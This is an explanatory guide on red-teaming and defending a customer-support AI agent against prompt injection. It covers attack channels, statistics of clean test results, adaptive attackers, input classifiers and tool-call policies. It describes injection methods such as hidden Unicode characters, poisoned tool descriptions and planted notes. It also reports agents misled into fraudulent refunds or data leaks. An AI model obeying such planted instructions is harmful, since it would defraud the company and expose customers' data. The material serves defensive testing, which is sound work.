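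Screening the company's four servers would cost about $7. The result would not show whether the agent obeys instructions in what it reads, and it would be reliable only if the descriptions were accurate. MCPSEC also checks each tool separately, so it cannot find attacks that combine servers.

### Defining a successful attack

The tester next decides which actions count as a successful attack, in terms a program can check. For the support agent, these could be a refund that the order history does not justify, a reply containing another customer's data, and a change to any record other than the ticket author's. After each run, a script compares the test databases and outgoing messages with what they should contain, ignoring the agent's account of what it did.

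A second language model could grade the runs with less preparation than fixed checks require, but the choice of grader affects the result. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering many model families, a model judge classed 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, compared with 15.4% for fixed checks.

The test script should record the harmful calls the agent proposed separately from those that ran. If the gateway blocks a fraudulent refund, the attack has failed, but the agent still followed the attacker's instructions and only the gateway prevented the refund.

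Attackers can also corrupt the task the user asked for. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, built 90 test cases in which the attacker tampers with something the task depends on, such as a decision rule or the current state of an account. Most benchmarks instead try to redirect the agent to a new goal. A defence that detects and removes suspicious text reduced the success rate of attacks on the agent's goal to 2.4%, but attacks on what the agent observed still succeeded 9.5% of the time, and attacks on its picture of the current state 12.1%. A defence that restricts tools lowered the success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%, because the agent mostly used the expected tools with the wrong values.

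For example, the support agent could refund $190 for a genuine double charge of $19. The agent calls the right tool for the right customer, so a test that checks only for unexpected tools would record a pass. The script also has to check the amount.

### Planting instructions in each channel

The tester then plants instructions in everything the agent reads. For example, a tester running 300 trials might use tickets for half of them, because anyone can write a ticket.

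| What the agent reads | Who could plant text there | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket messages | Anyone | 150 |
| Customer records | The agent, by copying from a ticket | 50 |
| Wiki articles | Staff, by pasting in a customer's complaint | 25 |
| Confirmations from the payments server | Whoever controls that server | 25 |
| Tool descriptions on all four servers | Whoever publishes or alters a server | 50 |

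Each set should cover every harmful action the agent could take in that session. For example, a wiki article might contain an instruction to issue a refund, even though the wiki server has no write tools.

A good test result in one environment may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's latest model, failed on all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

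Test results also depend on the client, particularly for poisoned tool descriptions. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four kinds of poisoning on seven MCP clients. Five did not check the descriptions before passing them to the model. Six of the seven used the same model, yet the outcomes differed between clients. The company therefore learns little about its own risk if it tests a server through a client other than the one its agent uses.

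### Running the system as deployed

The test should use the deployed versions of the model, the company's instructions, the client, the gateway and the servers. The tester replaces only the data and external systems, using invented customers, a copy of each database and a payment system that moves no money. *CodeIPI* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's test for coding agents, is a useful example to follow. It runs the agent in a container with no outbound connections and plants fake secrets there, so a tester can see whether the agent reveals them.

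Testing the model alone can miss a weakness elsewhere in the product. In Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report of the company's safety tests, attacks on coding tasks succeeded in 9.26% of attempts. A filter meant to stop misuse for hacking had sent about 95% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so a customer who tested it without the filter could have missed the weakness.

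The system card also corrects a mistake in earlier tests. Gray Swan, the security firm that ran them, had labelled some runs "without thinking", but a changed default setting had left the model's extended reasoning on. The invented company should therefore log the settings in effect during each run as well as those it requested.

A company also cannot assume that its safeguards will work as well after it switches to a different model, such as a cheaper one. In *NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks, undefended agents running on two small open models took unsafe actions in more than 90% of attacks. When a second model judged the actions, one of those agents still did so in 28.75% of attacks.

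### Checking that the agent still does its job

The tester should run the same tasks without planted instructions and record how many the agent completes, before and after adding any defence, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. The tester should also measure completion under attack, because an attacker who fails to get a refund may still stop the agent from helping a customer. In *INFUSE*, GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of tasks without an injection and 62.6% with one in its input, according to the judging model.

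The harmless set should include tickets that resemble attacks, such as one from a customer who forwards a suspicious email and asks whether the company sent it. Ten of UK AISI's 45 samples are harmless, and no model flagged any of them. But ten samples are too few to show that a particular agent has a low false alarm rate. An agent that flags a quarter of harmless tickets would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the ten.

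### What a clean result proves

If each attack succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The company therefore needs about 300 independent trials with no successful attacks to show that the rate is below 1%. If one attack succeeds, it needs about 473 trials in total to support the same claim. The rate for each channel is less certain than the rate for the mixture tested, because each channel has fewer trials. If none of the 50 attacks through tool descriptions succeeded, that would only rule out a rate above about 6% for that channel.

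An evaluation from July 2026 shows how much the assumption of independence matters. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company commissioned a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, to compare Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios, which it had kept from Anthropic, 10 times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. In Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review mode, an automated check decides whether an action may run.

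| System | Attack success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% for each | 0 of 720 for each |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review mode | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Full Access mode | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would give an upper bound of about 0.4% on the attack success rate. But the ten runs of each scenario repeat much the same attack on the same task. If all ten always ended the same way, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and the bound would be about 4%.

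The true figure depends on how closely repeated runs of the same scenario agree. If their correlation is r, the 720 attempts are equivalent to roughly 720/(1 + 9r) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, that is about 131, which gives a bound of 2.3%. Anthropic did not publish this correlation, but its other tests suggest that successes cluster. In the browser test in its September system card, 29 of 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded without safeguards, and all 29 were in 10 of the 110 scenarios. If successes had been independent and equally likely in every scenario, they would have been spread over about 26.

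The Trajectory Labs result also provides very little evidence about what auto mode contributes. With Claude Code's permission checks turned off, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, which leaves auto mode almost nothing to stop. The fall from 19.03% to 5.83% is much clearer evidence that Auto-review works, even though Codex had the worse final score.

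The test also does not show which product is safer today. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not included in the reported results, so no reported system faced attacks designed for it. Both products used the same browser connection, which lacked the safeguards built into the vendors' own browser extensions. Anthropic acknowledges that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review that could change the results.

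### A low rate still leaves room for many attempts

An attacker can keep trying after a failure. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, 100 independent attempts have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, because 1 − 0.995^100 is 0.39. A company whose tests show only that the rate is below 1% could still have a rate just under 1%, which would give an attacker with 100 tickets about a 63% chance.

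In practice, the chance of a successful attack usually rises more slowly with repeated attempts than the simple calculation predicts, because some scenarios can't be broken however often the attacker tries. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for an older model, which failed 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been 99%. The calculation is still a reasonable warning for the support agent, which handles 1,000 tickets a day. An attacker could spread 100 attempts over a month without noticeably changing the number of tickets.

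The company should report two rates: the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. In one of Gray Swan's coding tests, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 2.68% of attempts but in 27 of 40 scenarios. The first rate is relevant when an attacker gets one try, and the second when the attacker can keep trying.

### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

These calculations apply only to attacks like those in the test. A fixed set of attacks gets easier over time because developers learn to block them, while a real attacker can change an attack that fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that attacks adapted to a defence could get past twelve published defences. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of them, although the originally published rates were mostly near zero.

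In an adaptive test, the tester or an automated attacker keeps revising the attack based on how the agent responds. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learns by attacking earlier Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, then makes 200 attempts per scenario against newer models. The following results for Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for that model and its September card for Fable 5.1.

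| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|
| July, no added safeguards | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| September, some requests answered by an older model | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| September, stronger version of Shade | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| The same, with a screen on what the agent reads | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The rise from 2.68% to 90.93% came from a better attacker, which had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. A company that had tested only with the earlier version of the attacker would have concluded that attacks rarely worked. The added screen blocked most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but some still got through in every scenario.

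Anthropic cautions that the test deliberately favors the attacker. Shade trains on the same scenarios it later attacks, while a real attacker usually does not know how the target is set up and risks being noticed after many failures. That caution is fair, so the company running the support agent should not read 90.93% as a forecast. But the agent is easier to study than many internal systems, because anyone can send it a ticket and read the reply.

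Testing with a weak adaptive attacker can give the same false assurance as testing with a fixed set of attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes Siren as the only reproducible open-source tool of this kind, and reports that it rarely succeeded even against the previous generation of models. The researchers then used a group of cooperating agents that shared notes while searching for attacks. After testing with the strongest versions of this method, they concluded in November 2026 that even the most robust models remained vulnerable. The company should first try its chosen attacker on a deliberately undefended agent. If the attacker fails there, its failure against the real system is not evidence that the system is secure.

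### What published benchmarks are good for

Older public test suites no longer distinguish well between leading models. AgentDojo, from 2024, is now of little use for measuring the latest systems, but its test environment can still help in building scenarios. In July 2026, Anthropic said its models had saturated most public benchmarks, and it stopped reporting one on which they had been near the top for several releases.

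The September card instead uses Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, built with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to attack leading models, then selects the attacks that work on many of the models. The card's version of the benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer. The success rate against most other models was between 24% and 53%.

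Comparisons between developers need care. Models that contestants attacked tend to score worse because the attacks were developed against them. Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets. It tested its models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, while other developers' public services may have included some.

The scores also become outdated quickly. Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% in the July card and 4.8% in the September card, after Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks. Another model also answered some requests in the later test, so the additions may not explain the whole increase.

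A benchmark can help the invented company choose a model, since models with rates of 1% and 50% on the same attacks are very different starting points. A benchmark result is not enough to approve the tickets server, because none of these benchmarks includes the company's refund rules, customer records or combination of tools.

### Who should run the test

People who did not build the agent and do not need the server approved should run the test. The company's security team could do this, with an outside firm for tier 3 if the budget allows. A vendor's own results are useful evidence about its product, but the vendor has not tested the customer's session and has a reason to choose favourable conditions.

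The testers should also keep some attacks secret from the builders. Anthropic describes a two-week pilot in which Apollo Research, a safety testing organisation, attacked auto mode. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. A retest after a fix therefore needs both new and old attacks.

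If any harmful action succeeds, the builders should fix the cause before they test the agent again. If attacks on an agent succeed 0.5% of the time, it still has a 22% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure, so a team that keeps rerunning the test without fixing anything will eventually pass by luck.

The builders may be able to fix the cause without a better model. They could remove the refund tool, restrict updates to a few fields, or add a rule outside the model that rejects any refund that does not match a charge. They would then repeat the test on the restricted system, including the harmless tickets.

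### When a pass expires

A pass applies to one configuration, and the company should repeat the test when any of the following changes:

- the model, including a switch made by its vendor or a new fallback model
- a tool, its description or the server version
- the set of servers in the session, or who can write what the agent reads
- the agent's instructions, permissions or safeguards

The company should also set an expiry date, perhaps six months for tier 2 and three for tier 3, because attacks improve even when the agent stays the same. After a small change, the company may need to rerun only the scenarios that the change could affect. For example, if the wiki vendor corrects a spelling mistake in a tool description, the company might rerun only the 50 trials on tool descriptions. A new model requires the full set.

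### Whether the test is worth the delay

Running 300 trials means processing 300 tickets, which is less than a third of the support agent's daily work. Writing 300 different scenarios takes much longer. If one tester can write and check ten a day, the set takes six working weeks, and the company has to wait that long for a server it may need now.

For tier 2, the company could accept 60 scenarios run five times each, which one tester could write in six days. All 300 attempts would have to fail, as in the longer test. The upper bound would range from about 1% if repeated runs were fully independent to nearly 5% if they always agreed. This shorter test is a reasonable compromise for changes that staff can reverse. For tier 3, where a successful attack may send out money or private data, the company should keep the 300 separate scenarios and add an adaptive attacker. The support agent's sessions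 are all in tier 3, so it needs the longer test, but retests can reuse most of the scenarios.

A zero-failure rule would sometimes delay a fairly robust system. An agent with a true failure rate of only 0.1% would fail a 300-trial test about 26% of the time. The company could allow one failure in a longer test, but this would mean approving a system with a known working attack. The stricter rule is better for refunds and customer data.

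The strongest argument against a mandatory test is that a pass will make people careless. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on a test in which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. Even if the scenarios are treated as independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 2.3%, and the test covered only one product with its safeguards on.

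After Anthropic published the Trajectory Labs result, Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, asked for "more independent confirmation" and doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack hidden in a malicious software package. Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode with a claimed success rate of 80%. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first called it prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that it was slightly different, because the model had misjudged its surroundings and run harmful code without being instructed to by a website. The earlier test could have been accurate about prompt injection and still not have covered this attack.

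The test is still worth running, because without it the company would know even less about its agent. A failure gives the builders a working attack to fix, which is stronger evidence than a pass, since a pass depends on the attacks tried. The company can reduce false confidence by writing the test's limits into the approval. For the support agent, the record would list the versions tested, the 300 clean trials and the expiry date, and would state that attacks could still succeed up to about 1% of the time. It would also require every tier 3 control to stay in place.

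## Cleaning and screening what the agent reads

An agent that passes its injection test may still obey an attack that the test didn't include, so the company also tries to keep hostile text away from it. Content sanitisation means removing, marking or screening suspicious material before the agent reads it. Some methods use fixed rules, while others depend on a model's judgment. The company should apply the fixed rules first so that no model has to judge the text they remove.

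### Why a prompt cannot be escaped like a database query

Web developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats that text as part of the command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent safeguard, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it.

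Suppose a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it. A developer can put the CV between quotation marks, but the model can still follow the instruction. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" doesn't help much, because an attacker can keep rewording them. David C therefore doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully fixed, and advises developers to limit the actions available to a model that follows injected instructions.

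Screening is harder in customer support because the agent is supposed to act on some instructions from outsiders, such as a ticket that says "please refund the second charge." A screen therefore can't remove every instruction from tickets. It would have to separate the requests a customer is allowed to make from those they aren't, which depends on the account and the refund rules.

### Dropping and restricting fields

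The surest protection is to withhold text the task doesn't need. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs one email address but calls a tool that also returns a phone number, a description and comments. An attacker could put an instruction in any free-text field. If the invented company's records server leaves out the notes field, an instruction there can't reach the agent, however it is worded. But the agent also loses useful notes, such as one saying that a colleague has already promised the customer a refund.

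A server can also filter by author. GitHub (2025) added a "lockdown mode" to its MCP server that withholds text in public repositories if it was written by anyone without permission to change the code. The tickets server could not use such a filter, because all its authors are strangers. Fixed filters can also have bugs. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) describes a flaw in lockdown mode that made a shared server run every user's checks with the first user's credentials.

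For the fields that remain, ordinary code can enforce a schema, which fixes the type, format and length of each value. For example, an attacker cannot fit an instruction into an eight-digit order number. But a schema does not stop a false value in the right format. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user asks the agent to send a payment to a doctor, and the attacker has planted a valid email address that belongs to someone else. Strict formats also reject legitimate data, such as a foreign postcode that the developer forgot to allow.

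The ticket itself has to stay free text. Limiting it to 2,000 characters, for example, would leave less room for elaborate attacks, but a one-sentence attack can still work. The company should send longer tickets to staff instead of cutting them short, since the order number may come at the end.

### Removing hidden text and invisible characters

Attackers can write text that a model can read but a person can't see. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes a block of invisible "tag" characters that can spell out a whole sentence. According to Robust Intelligence (2024), their only remaining legitimate use is in certain flag emojis, so a filter can delete them with almost no effect on legitimate text. Attackers can also encode letters as runs of zero-width characters, but a filter has to remove these more selectively because some Indian scripts and many combined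 emojis use them legitimately.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often five OpenAI and Anthropic models followed such hidden instructions. Each trivia question had a visible correct answer and a concealed instruction to give a different one. Without tools or hints about the encoding, the models followed the instruction at most 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running code, they followed it 0% to 11% of the time, rising to 98% to 100% in the worst cases when the prompt also explained how to decode the characters. The low figures are more relevant here because the support agent has no code tool, and an attacker who can only write tickets can't add that explanation to the company's own instructions. The filter is still worth having because it takes little effort to run and staff who check a ticket should see the same text as the agent.

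By default, GitHub's server removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and unrendered text in code blocks. An HTML filter can damage code, for example by turning `mut_raw_ptr<int>` into `mut_raw_ptr`, which matters if customers send in programs for the agent to debug. None of these filters affects instructions written in visible text.

### Marking where each passage came from

Marking leaves the text intact and tells the model which parts are data. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* recommends enclosing a database record in `<record>` tags and telling the model never to treat anything inside them as an instruction. The software should also remove any closing tag that a customer types, or an attacker could end the marked passage early. Removing these tags protects the boundary, much as escaping protects a database query, but the model can still follow instructions inside the tags.

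Yu and colleagues tested delimiters on three open models in AgentDojo, using the strongest of three standard attacks. The attack success rate fell from 26.5% to 23.3% on gpt-oss-120b, from 22.2% to 13.2% on Llama 3.1 70B, and from 29.8% to 25.1% on Qwen3 32B. Without an attack, gpt-oss and Llama completed more tasks with delimiters than without them, while Qwen completed about three percentage points fewer. Marking therefore does little harm to normal task completion but gives weak protection. Source labels are more useful outside the model, where a gateway can use them to restrict later tool calls.

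### Screening with a classifier

An injection classifier is a model, usually small, that scores text for signs of an attack. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen of them on the kind of text an agent reads. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without running an agent. This produced results known to be harmless. Liu then repeated the calls with attacks planted in the data. τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu also used BIPIA, a set of emails, tables and code answers with planted instructions.

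The table shows six of the classifiers. The false alarm rates are for each classifier's default setting, but the detection rates are for a setting adjusted to give 1% false alarms on the same benchmark. The miss rate is 100% minus the detection rate.

| Classifier | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Detected, AgentDojo | Detected, τ-bench | Detected, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
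| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A company that chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score would get a classifier that misses almost 98% of AgentDojo's attacks. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA inputs. It also gave the highest possible attack score to a tool result that said only "Password updated." Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and either benchmark. Its developers had trained it on tool results with planted instructions, so its training data resembled the text it would have to screen.

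The τ-bench results are less reassuring for a support agent than they may look, because Liu planted those attacks in product names inside database records, and a customer's ticket is more like a BIPIA email. On BIPIA, Horizon-Labs caught only 37.7% of attacks. Part of the gap arises because many BIPIA attacks ask for an unrelated, harmless task, and nearly every classifier missed those. The company should therefore test a classifier on its own tickets and check how much text the classifier reads, since several ignore everything after the first 512 tokens. All of Liu's attacks were fixed, so an attacker who adapts to the classifier would lower these detection rates.

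### Extracting fields with a model that has no tools

Alternatively, a separate model can read the ticket and pass on only the facts the agent needs. For the double charge, this model might return the complaint type, the order number and the disputed amount. It has no tools, so an attacker who controls it can't issue a refund directly. Ordinary code checks each value against a schema before the agent receives it.

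Yu and colleagues tested a related design. Before reading a tool result, the model specifies the expected data, format and limits. It then extracts only the data that fits. For long text that the agent must read whole, a second step gives the text to a model and checks whether it tries to call a tool. If it does, the system removes the passage that triggered the call.

| Model | Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
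|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 61.9% | 26.5% |
| | Classifier (ProtectAI) | 39.2% | 4.1% |
| | Extraction and tool-call check | 48.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 49.5% | 22.2% |
| | Classifier (ProtectAI) | 34.0% | 5.3% |
| | Extraction and tool-call check | 28.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | None | 83.5% | 29.8% |
| | Classifier (ProtectAI) | 37.1% | 6.3% |
| | Extraction and tool-call check | 45.4% | 0.1% |

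The combined method stopped nearly every attack, but Qwen completed only about half as many tasks. The tool-call check caused much of that loss because it often deleted harmless text. With extraction alone and access to the whole conversation, Qwen completed 72.2% of tasks. More capable models would probably lose less, though Yu and colleagues did not test any of the leading ones.

Extraction, like a schema, does not stop false values, so the company still has to check the disputed amount against its own payment records. Extraction also drops any information the schema has no field for, such as a customer's mention of a recent bereavement. It works best for routine complaints, with an "other" category that goes to staff.

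### Why most alarms are false

A classifier with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose that one of the support agent's 5,000 daily tool results is malicious, and the screen has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. The 4,999 harmless results then produce about 50 false alarms a day, while the malicious one produces 0.9 real alarms on average, so only about 1 in 57 alarms is real. The screen also misses an attack about once every ten days.

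Better detection would hardly improve this ratio, because even a screen that caught every attack would be right only once in 51 alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would make about 1 alarm in 7 real. The company could also screen only the 1,000 ticket messages, where most attacks would arrive. If the error rates stayed the same, there would be about 10 false alarms a day and 1 alarm in 12 would be real, but the company would no longer screen records or wiki pages.

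A larger share of alarms are real during an attack. If someone sends 100 malicious tickets in a day, about 90 of the 139 alarms are real. A sudden rise in alarms therefore deserves attention, even when staff have learned that a single alarm is usually false.

### An audit of a layered defence

Even accurate published error rates can be hard to interpret. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own system, CASCADE, by examining its decision on each of 5,000 test texts (3,479 malicious and 1,521 harmless).

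CASCADE labels each text "allow", "review" or "block". Rules check for typical attack wording, and a second layer compares the text's meaning with that of 565 reference texts. A local Llama 3 model can then recheck some uncertain cases. The results depend heavily on whether "review" counts as an alarm.

| Version | What counts as an alarm | Attacks detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Llama 3 | Review or block | 94.77% | 11.70% |
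| Without Llama 3 | Block only | 0.80% | 1.51% |
| With Llama 3 | Review or block | 94.77% | 11.70% |
| With Llama 3 | Block only | 42.28% | 4.73% |

No system achieved both the 94.77% detection rate and the 1.51% false alarm rate. Without Llama 3, CASCADE blocked only 51 texts and sent 3,424, or 68.5%, to a person. Adding Llama 3 took about 2.5 seconds for each text it checked and moved 1,492 texts from "review" to "block", 49 of them harmless. The first and third rows of the table are identical even though this greatly reduced the number of texts people had to review.

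The way the test data was put together also improved the headline figures. About two-thirds of the texts were made by placing another text, nearly always one already in the set, inside a fixed wrapper that imitated a tool call. Four of the five wrappers appeared only on attacks and contained attack phrases of their own, while the fifth appeared only on harmless texts. A rule that checked only the wrapper would have caught 72.84% of the attacks with no false alarms. On texts without wrappers or duplicates, CASCADE detected 85.84% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 21.13%. At that rate, the support agent would have over 1,000 false alarms a day instead of 50. Even these figures may be optimistic, because the developers had tuned the system on the same data.

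The audit also found that CASCADE did not work as its developers had described. Its normal blocking rule blocked texts only among the first 48, during a warm-up period. When CASCADE ran without Llama 3, all 23 harmless texts it blocked had triggered a check meant for outgoing responses that was mistakenly running on incoming text. This check reacted to words such as "password", and one of the blocked texts asked a common support question, how to reset a forgotten password.

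Other developers' figures are also hard to compare. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed six other MCP defences and found usable false alarm rates for only three. For one of them, MCPShield, the rate ranged from 2.35% to 29.41% depending on the underlying model. A buyer should ask what counts as an alarm, how many cases go to a person and where the test data came from.

### Where the screen sits

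A server is the best place to filter by author or field, because it has the original records and can protect every client that connects. But a malicious server will not clean its own output, so the company also needs a check that it controls.

A gateway can apply the same screen to every server. Google's screening service, Model Armor, can do this for Google's own MCP servers. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes three sensitivity settings, with false alarm risks from "very low" to "high", but gives no measured rates. The service does not decode formats such as Base64. It also examines each message separately, so an attacker could try spreading an instruction over several messages. According to Google Cloud, when the service screens traffic to Google's MCP servers, it checks tool calls and their results but not lists of tools, so an instruction in a poisoned tool description would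 reach the agent.

The company can screen tool descriptions separately, and only when a server changes, so it can accept more false alarms. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of one such method on 503 tools. With the model Qwen3-14B, the method missed 3.5% of the injected descriptions and wrongly flagged 12.7% of the harmless ones. With Mistral-7B, it missed 56.2% of the injected descriptions.

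The model's provider can also do the screening. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe on the company's servers that scans tool results before they reach the agent. Customers don't have to install anything, but they may lose the protection if they switch providers. The post gives error rates for a separate classifier that checks the agent's actions, but not for the probe. The screen tested in Anthropic's September system card stopped most, but not all, of the strongest attacker's attempts.

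### Blocking, warning or raising the tier

The company should begin by recording alarms without acting on them. Google Cloud recommends this, and AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a similar "Detect (no action)" setting. The support agent would read 35,000 tool results in a week, so a screen with a 1% false alarm rate would raise about 350 false alarms. Staff could read them all and adjust the threshold before the screen affected any customer.

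Blocking flagged text gives the strongest protection when the alarm is right, but a single false alarm can stop a whole task. In Liu's test, ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 69.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. The support agent reads about five results per ticket, so a 1% false alarm rate would interrupt about 49 tickets a day if the errors were independent. An attacker could also exploit blocking by planting suspicious text in a page the agent needs. Blocking is best for content the agent can do without, such as one of several search results.

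Anthropic's probe instead adds a warning next to the suspicious text, instructing the agent to distrust it and return to the user's request. A false alarm does very little harm because the agent can carry on. But the defense depends on the warning being heeded by the same model the attacker is trying to control.

Raising the session's tier leaves the text in place and tightens the checks on what the agent does next. The support agent's sessions are already in tier 3, so an alarm could mean that a person must approve every remaining write, including those a fixed rule would otherwise allow. With about one write per ticket, this adds roughly 50 approvals a day, compared with 1,000 if a person had to approve every write. A false alarm delays the customer's answer but doesn't block it. Raising the tier and warning the model is probably the best default for the company.

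The absence of an alarm should never lower a tier, because a missed attack looks the same as harmless text. David C recommends a rule that doesn't depend on alarms, taken from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, once the support agent opened a ticket, it could look up only that customer's orders.

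## Writing rules that allow, limit or block tool calls

A tool-call policy is a rule that ordinary software applies to each call the model proposes. It can allow, limit or block the call, or send it to a person, regardless of the model's reasons for proposing it. For example, a policy can remove the support agent's access to other customers' orders when the agent opens a ticket. This restriction has to be enforced outside the agent because, if it were only in the agent's instructions, instructions in the ticket could override it.

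Microsoft's *Information-flow control* offers designers the rule of thumb that any action an agent can take for its user can also happen by mistake or because of a prompt injection. Limiting the agent's tool calls guards against both, and calls are easier to check than text because each has a name and typed arguments.

Software can compare those arguments with facts the model cannot change. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a retail agent that read a planted note claiming the customer had already approved a transaction. Without a policy, the agent billed the price difference on an exchange to an attacker's gift card. When a policy was in place, the software checked the account, found neither a confirmation nor that card, and refused the call.

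### Four places to check a call

The client has access to the whole conversation, so it can apply rules that depend on what the agent has read. It can also check tools built into the agent, such as a command line, which don't go through an MCP server. But users can often turn a client's checks off or leave them off. In GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, Microsoft's data-flow checks run only if the user sets a feature flag, and they cover only selected tools from GitHub's own server.

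A gateway applies one set of rules to every client. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a gateway that is the only route to the systems behind it and refuses any action it cannot record. If there is another route, an agent can bypass the rules without trying to. For this reason, *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) warns that its proxy mode cannot protect an agent's built-in tools. The invented company should therefore make its payments server accept connections only from the gateway. It should also confirm that the gateway verifies its callers. An AWS tutorial turns this verification off "for simplicity" but tells readers to use it in production.

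The payments server has the business data, so it can compare a refund with the original charge. But a vendor could remove that check in an update, and a second server connected to the same payment account might never have had it.

The target system's own permissions are the last check. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) has the gateway control whether a caller may reach a tool, while the target system controls which data the caller may access. This last check still works if a call bypasses the other three, provided the credential has narrow permissions. In the Supabase theft described earlier, the assistant's credential bypassed the database's rules, so this check was missing too.

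The company should enforce each rule in the system closest to the target that has the facts the rule needs. The payment system records which card a customer used, so it can restrict refunds to that card. It has no record of which ticket the agent has open, so the gateway has to enforce rules that depend on the ticket.

### Kinds of rule

The simplest policy is an allowlist of tools the agent may call. It is easy to review, but a tool's name gives little information about a particular call. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a policy system from Google, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. The allowlist has to include the tool for sending money, which lets the agent send any amount to anyone.

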